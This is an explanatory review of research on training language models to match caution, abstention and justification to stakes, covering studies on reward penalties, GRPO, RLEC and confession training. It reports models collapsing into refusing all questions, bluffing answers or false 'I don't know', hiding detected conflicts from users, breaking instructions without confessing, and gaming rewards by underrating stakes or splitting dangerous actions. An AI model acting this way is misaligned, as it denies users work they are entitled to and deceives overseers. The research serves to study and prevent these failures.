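Luo and colleagues expected models to carry out fewer high-stakes requests than low-stakes ones and to point out the error more often when the stakes were high. Only Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 carried out fewer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed little or no difference. Models pointed out the error about as often at high stakes as at low stakes. When GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B refused, they were much more likely to suggest an alternative if the stakes were high.

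The models' responses depended much more on how believable the document was. In the high-stakes tasks, models pointed out almost all of the least plausible errors but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which a doctor would also find hardest to spot.

The researchers' prediction is open to question because pointing out an error takes only a sentence, and a student would want to know about it too. A model that warned everyone would be better than one that warned only hospitals, even though it would not adjust to stakes. The more serious problem is that the models often failed to warn the hospital.

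Of the two models that became more cautious, Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often, while GPT-5.4 more often did the task and corrected the error. A clear correction is probably more useful to a hospital, because someone who only gets a refusal may still copy the false advice into the protocol.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning traces than in the short justifications they gave the user, so they sometimes identified it without telling the user. An agency that counted only refusals, or read only reasoning traces, would miss this failure.

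### How far wording explains the results

An experiment on a small model offers one possible sign that models represent stakes rather than just react to phrases. In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B 50 high-stakes and 50 low-stakes prompts. They recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and subtracted the low-stakes average from the high-stakes average. Adding this difference to the model's activations made its answer to an everyday question more hesitant, and subtracting it made its answer to a high-stakes question more direct.

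The examples suggest that the difference contained more than stakes. When someone asked whether a 20-minute walk or some stretching would be better, the altered model advised them to consider their long-term finances before buying a laptop. The researchers took their prompts from a set of questions about topics such as break-ups, jobs and investments, so they may have found a direction for serious personal topics. A hesitant tone is also weak evidence of caution, because a model can add the word "carefully" to a bad recommendation.

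The studies by Luo and by Collins avoid this confusion of topic and stakes. Luo's team changed only the request that came with a document, and most models behaved much the same way in both versions. When Collins's team changed only the label on the projects, the choices changed a great deal. But the label named the stakes outright, so a model could pass that test by associating the words "high stakes" with accuracy, even if it couldn't recognise a high-stakes case without a label. A disabled worker's file rarely has such a label, so an agency would have to rate the stakes itself and put the rating in the prompt.

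Even that may not be enough, because the models in the first experiment were given the exact penalty for a wrong answer and still almost never abstained. Other changes in wording can have large effects even when the stakes stay the same. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) varied how an earlier claim appeared in a conversation. Gemma's abstention rate fell by 31.9 percentage points when the assistant had stated the claim confidently, and gpt-oss's rose by 41.3 points when a user insisted on it. A similar gap in abstention between low-stakes and high-stakes prompts could therefore come from tone alone.

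On this evidence, models' choices respond to stakes most reliably when the prompt states the stakes explicitly. Their willingness to abstain depends at least as much on how the prompt offers that option as on the stakes. Their effort depends mainly on the task's difficulty and the user's effort setting, and what they disclose hardly changes with stakes. The newest agents are more cautious when a second record matches, which is an improvement, but they were not tested at different stakes, so this is evidence only of caution about ambiguity.

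An operator can test whether a model responds to stakes or to wording by varying each separately in the same case. For example, an agency could raise a worker's possible loss from $300 to $30,000 without changing any other words, then keep the amount fixed and make the letter sound more urgent. If only the urgent tone changes the model's behaviour, the agency should not rely on the model to judge how much caution a case deserves.

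The agency could instead apply the confidence threshold in separate software. Moon tried this by estimating each answer's probability of being correct and withholding answers below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold never lets more answers through, regardless of the prompt. But when Moon calibrated the probabilities on one set of questions and applied them to another, the method did worse at a 75% threshold than offering the models "I abstain" as an option. An agency would therefore have to calibrate the probabilities on its own cases and check them again whenever the model or the mix of claimants changed.

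## Training models to match caution and justification to stakes

Separate software can withhold a model's uncertain answers, but developers have also tried to train models to do this themselves. The usual reward, as in the penalty tests, is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. The expected reward is therefore highest when the model answers only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

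But training adjusts a model in many small steps, and experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that the result can instead be a model that ignores the penalty, refuses everything or bluffs.

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that leading models almost never abstained when told the penalty, also developed a method called Reinforced Hesitation, which applies the penalty during training. They trained several copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles, with a different penalty for each copy. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out which islanders are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie.

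Without a penalty, the model answered almost every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%, although other figures in the paper imply about 3%. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of the answers it gave were right. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether.

The trade-off was less favourable on competition mathematics, where they trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B:

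| Penalty in training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

The best of these models depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many points as a right answer earns, the model trained with a penalty of 10 scores about 0.35 points per question and the one trained with a penalty of 5 scores about 0.30. If a wrong answer loses only five times as many, the model trained with a penalty of 5 scores higher, at about 0.56 compared with 0.49.

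Some of the abstentions were unnecessary. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer whenever it is more than 91% likely to be right. On one logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty was right every time, but the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of attempts.

An operator can also undo the caution by asking repeatedly. When the researchers repeated each puzzle up to 64 times until the model with a penalty of 1 gave an answer, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its wrong answers from about 3% to about 7%. That may be a good trade for puzzles, but a company whose software keeps asking an agent to delete a database until it complies has in effect lowered the confidence threshold.

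Keeping a separate model for every level of stakes would be awkward for an organisation that handles both spam and disability benefits, so Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on the mathematics problems with random penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the random ones, did slightly better. This suggests the model trained on random penalties had mostly learned to act as if the penalty were always average.

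### Why a model can ignore its target

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their prompts specified how confident a model had to be before answering, and the penalty for a wrong answer matched that target. The model's abstention rate hardly changed with the target. It declined to answer too often even when the target was zero and a wrong guess carried no penalty. They concluded that training on so many targets had made the learning signal too noisy.

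He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning. GRPO works as follows:

1. The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response receives a reward.
2. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
3. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are.
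4. It makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely, in proportion to the size of the result.

Suppose a model writes eight responses, of which four are wrong answers and four are abstentions. The table follows one of the wrong answers through these steps at two targets:

| | Target of 50% | Target of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
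| Group's average reward | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Reward minus average | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Group's standard deviation | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Result after dividing | −1 | −1 |

The penalty for the mistake is nine times as large at the higher target, but the model gets the same correction. This happens whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome, because widening the gap between them increases the standard deviation by the same factor. If all eight responses have the same outcome, the model learns nothing from them. Only groups that include right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can preserve information about the size of the penalty. These groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the number of responses to 16 did not solve the problem.

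RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. The wrong answer in the example then gets −0.5 at the lower target and −4.5 at the higher one, so the model can learn the difference. But the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 100%. At a target of 99% it is 99, and a few questions at that target could overwhelm everything else the model is learning.

RLEC therefore multiplies all three rewards by (1 − p)^b, where p is the target and b rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. When b reaches 1, a right answer at a target of 90% earns 0.1 instead of 1, and a wrong answer loses 0.9 instead of 9. Answering is still worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 90%, because every reward has shrunk by the same factor. Early in training, the large differences in reward teach the model to distinguish the targets, and later the smaller rewards keep training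 stable. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when the researchers kept b at 0 throughout. When they kept it at 1, the model did not learn to distinguish the targets, probably because the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer is then exactly 1 at every target.

He and colleagues tested a model with 4 billion parameters on eight sets of questions. As the target accuracy in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At the highest target, its accuracy was still about nine percentage points too low.

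The shortfall depended on the subject. The model met every target on grade-school mathematics. It did much worse on a set of obscure factual questions, of which it got about 5% right when it had to answer. Its accuracy there was an average of 38 percentage points below the target, compared with 39 for a model trained in the ordinary way. A version with 30 billion parameters did little better, with an average shortfall of 37 points.

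The division in GRPO probably doesn't explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' single model responded weakly, because they used a version of the method that leaves it out. They used unscaled penalties and a fairly short training run, but nobody has shown that either was the cause.

### When penalties teach a model to refuse

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan et al., 2026) offers an explanation for models that refuse everything. It shows that when a model chooses between answering and abstaining, the strength with which training can change that choice is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers often add a pull towards the original model to stop training from changing it too much, but that pull shrinks by the same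 factor, so it stops working when the model rarely answers and the pull is most needed.

A model can learn to refuse every question when answering them all would lose points on average. Training then makes it less likely to answer any question, including those it could get right, because the same parts of the network control the choice for all of them. The average reward rises as this happens, from minus two to zero for a model that was losing two points per question, so a developer who looks only at the reward might think that training is going well.

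Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard factual questions and checked it on 500 questions that it could still answer correctly 94–97% of the time. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. The probability stayed at 100% when the researchers removed the rewards for only the hard questions. In a larger model, the probability fell just as quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

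This may also explain what happened in the puzzle experiment, though Che and colleagues did not analyse it. A model that is right 84% of the time would break even if it answered everything at a penalty of about 5. The models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 kept answering. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one point but recovered, and the model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing everything.

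The same difficulty arises with actions. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained models to switch to a safe fallback when acting would be unreliable. For example, an agent with a faulty login credential could leave the database alone and report the problem. They found that training was brittle when the fallback just earned a higher reward than failure and a lower one than success, but that models could learn when to fall back without examples labelled in advance.

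### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues recommend that a model always answer during training and report its confidence separately. The operator applies the threshold afterwards. The reward for the report is 1 − (outcome − confidence)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right.

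Used alone, this reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3, its expected reward is 0.79. If it gives an answer that is certainly wrong and reports 0, its reward is 1. A bonus of more than 1 point for each right answer removes this incentive.

With this combined reward, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers measured its confidence from its internal activity, so they did not test whether it could state its confidence equally well in words. Wu and colleagues did train a model to state its confidence, which worked much better than putting a target in the prompt.

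When a model reports its confidence, the operator can change the threshold for answering without retraining it. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that when mistakes were heavily penalized, this approach produced fewer right answers than training a model directly to abstain. With a penalty of 10 on the mathematics problems, the model that reported its confidence answered 42.7% correctly and 2.6% incorrectly after they applied the threshold. The model trained to abstain answered 62.9% correctly and 2.8% incorrectly.

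Another option is to leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to judge its answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared both approaches using Qwen3-14B. They ran reinforcement learning 12 times with four variants, but the differences between the variants were inconclusive. When the target in the prompt rose from 65% to 85%, the share of questions the model answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points in a variant whose reward ignored the target, so the drop was not evidence that the reward had worked.

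The judging model did better. On general-knowledge questions, it let users see 30.9% of answers, compared with 20.2% for a filter based on the original model's confidence. The error rate among the answers shown was also lower, at 14.5% instead of 23.0%. Training the judging model took less than a tenth as long as the reinforcement learning. But on a second set of questions, it still scored worse than refusing every question would have.

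These results don't rule out teaching abstention through reinforcement learning. Terven and colleagues used the same rewards as RLEC with b fixed at 1, the setting that failed to separate targets in He and colleagues' experiment. This could be one reason for the weak results, although the two teams used different models and training data.

### When training teaches bluffing

A justification usually contains some claims that are easy to check and others that are not. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for both. They asked a model whether a short program was correct. The model could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a computer could confirm. It could also answer "correct", which tests can't confirm, because a program that passes every test may still contain a bug. They therefore rewarded "correct"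 without checking it, so the model could always get some reward by bluffing that a buggy program was correct.

Suppose a model's examples of failure work 70% of the time and a working example earns 1 point. Looking for a bug is then worth 0.7 points on average. If an unchecked "correct" earns 0.5, looking for the bug pays better, but if it earns 0.8, bluffing does. In general, honesty should survive when

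p × r / b > 1

where p is the model's success rate at producing evidence that passes the check, r is the reward for such evidence, and b is the reward for the unchecked answer. A developer can calculate this ratio before training begins.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven settings involving logic problems, programs and grade-school mathematics. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. The exact threshold was less certain, and for the programs they could place it only between 0.95 and 2.

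Some runs slightly below the threshold of 1 also stayed honest, because the model got better at producing evidence during training. To test this, the researchers replaced the checker in some runs with a lottery that rewarded the model equally often at the start but ignored whether the evidence was valid. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five with the checker stayed honest and two were undecided, while all nine with the lottery ended up bluffing. The checker therefore caught bad evidence and also gave the model an incentive to produce better evidence.

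Rewarding evidence of bugs too heavily caused the opposite problem. At a ratio of 2, two programming models recognised correct programs about as often as before training, but at a ratio of 3 they called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer who wants a model to report problems should therefore also test it on cases without any.

Starting with a generous reward for evidence and reducing it later helped keep models honest. On the harder logic problems, models trained this way remained at least 67% honest at a ratio of 0.92. Models that started at that ratio fell to between 4% and 15% honest before partly recovering.

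Models that bluffed could still encode the truth internally. On the easier logic problems, a simple test of their internal activity could distinguish true cases from false ones even after their answers had collapsed. However, the study used only small models, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results come from a single run.

The same formula applies to the penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty is too high, abstaining is always worthwhile, and a model can bluff by falsely saying "I don't know." On the mathematics problems, the model was right about 70% of the time, so the predicted threshold was a penalty of about 2.3. A developer can estimate this threshold before training and avoid a penalty likely to teach the model to refuse.

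### Rewarding checkable solutions and confessions

In prover-verifier training, developers reward a strong model for solutions that a weaker model can check. OpenAI tested this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The strong model alternated between two roles, one rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model and the other for incorrect solutions that convinced it. The weaker model learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

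As training went on, people with limited time also became better at checking the solutions written in the honest role. When OpenAI rewarded only correct answers, the solutions became harder for people to check. The main drawback of training for checkable solutions was that accuracy improved only about half as much as it did when correctness was the sole aim. That loss of accuracy may be reasonable for a decision that someone must be able to challenge, but it would be wasteful for sorting spam.

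The method depends on knowing the right answers during training. Grade-school mathematics problems come with answer keys, but a benefits agency often can't find out whether a worker had recovered. To train a model this way, the agency would need past cases with reliable medical examinations, and the model might still learn to justify its decisions badly in other kinds of cases.

OpenAI's confession training, described in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), rewards a model for admitting its failures. After its main answer, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on the report's honesty and does not affect the reward for the main answer. If admitting a shortcut reduced the main reward, the model would learn to hide it.

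In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the trained model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. A confession can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't noticed, and it comes after the answer. The operator would need the report before an irreversible action runs. While there was still time to stop, an agent might then admit that it had not checked who else uses a database.

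### Obeying a target and recognising stakes

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and use them in training. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, because that is when stopping for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making reversible choices. OpenAI's Model Spec says models should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against the downsides of asking, and be more careful to express uncertainty when a mistake could do real harm.

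Both documents make caution depend on stakes, but neither gives a confidence threshold or lists the evidence that a justification must contain. They also call for a model to determine from the case how confident it should be. The abstention experiments did not test this, because the developers either fixed the penalty during training or stated it in the prompt. RLEC shows that a model can learn to follow a stated target, but not that it would read a disabled worker's file and determine that it should be 83% sure before recommending that the payments end.

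A developer could try to train this second ability with realistic cases that don't state the stakes, using penalties that people have set for each case. The model would have to infer the penalty from the facts. Until a model can do this reliably on new cases, people should keep setting the target.

### What a reward for justification would need

The results on abstention and bluffing suggest how a developer might reward justifications, although the following design is untested. The operator would rate the stakes of each decision, and that rating would determine the error penalty, λ, and the claims the model must support. The model would earn 1 point for a right decision if all the required claims passed a check, and lose λ points for a wrong decision or a claim that failed the check. It would earn 0 for referring the case to a person, and every word would subtract a small amount from its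 score.

Suppose the penalty for wrongly ending a disability benefit is 9, and a model has an 80% chance of making the right decision and having every claim pass the check. Recommending that payments end then has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should refer the case. If it opens the latest medical report and the chance rises to 95%, the expected reward becomes 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, which gives the model a reason to look for better evidence. The operator could set a penalty of 1 for wrongly hiding an email and require only a one-line reason.

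The length penalty has to be small enough that a necessary explanation is still worthwhile. If the penalty is 0.001 points per word, a 300-word justification reduces the expected reward in the benefit example from 0.5 to 0.2. A 600-word justification would reduce it to −0.1, and the model would do better by referring the case even though it had good evidence. The operator could avoid this by penalizing only the words beyond an allowance that grows with the stakes.

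The checker has to be reliable because the model will learn to write whatever bad justifications it accepts. For a benefits decision, software could confirm that a cited report exists and contains the stated finding, but a doctor would still have to check a sample of cases to see whether the findings support the conclusion. Developers could also train another model to write convincing but false justifications, as OpenAI did with solutions to math problems, and use them to improve the checker. Even if a perfect checker confirmed that the reasons were sound, the model might not have relied on them.

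### How a model could game it

Like an agent that rates its own actions, a model that set its own stakes could get more reward by underrating them. If it is 70% likely to be right, acting has an expected reward of −2 when the penalty for being wrong is 9, but 0.4 when the penalty is 1. An agent might also avoid a high rating by splitting one dangerous action into several steps that each look minor, so the operator should rate the combined effect of a plan as well as each step.

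A model could also refer too many cases. Since the stakes include the harm from not acting, a referral that causes a harmful delay should have a cost of its own. If that cost is a, acting becomes worthwhile when

p > (λ − a) / (1 + λ)

where p is the chance that the decision is right and its required claims pass the check. With a penalty of 9 and a delay cost of 1, the threshold falls from 90% to 80%. The developer should also regularly test the model on cases it is known to be able to handle, because a rising average reward can hide a collapse into refusing everything.

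A model rewarded for each confirmed claim could pad its explanation with true claims that are irrelevant to recovery, such as the worker's date of birth, job title and address. Rewarding only the required claims would remove most of this incentive. Reviewers could also delete a claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the claim probably added little.

Claims that something does not exist are harder to reward. An agent can prove that a program used a database yesterday by showing the log entry, but no single log entry can prove that nobody needs the database. Under Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, if the agent's evidence of use passes the check 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it passes, an unchecked claim that the database is unused should earn less than 0.6. But if the reward for that claim is too low, the agent may start reporting users that do not exist. The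 developer would have to train and test the agent on both used and abandoned databases.
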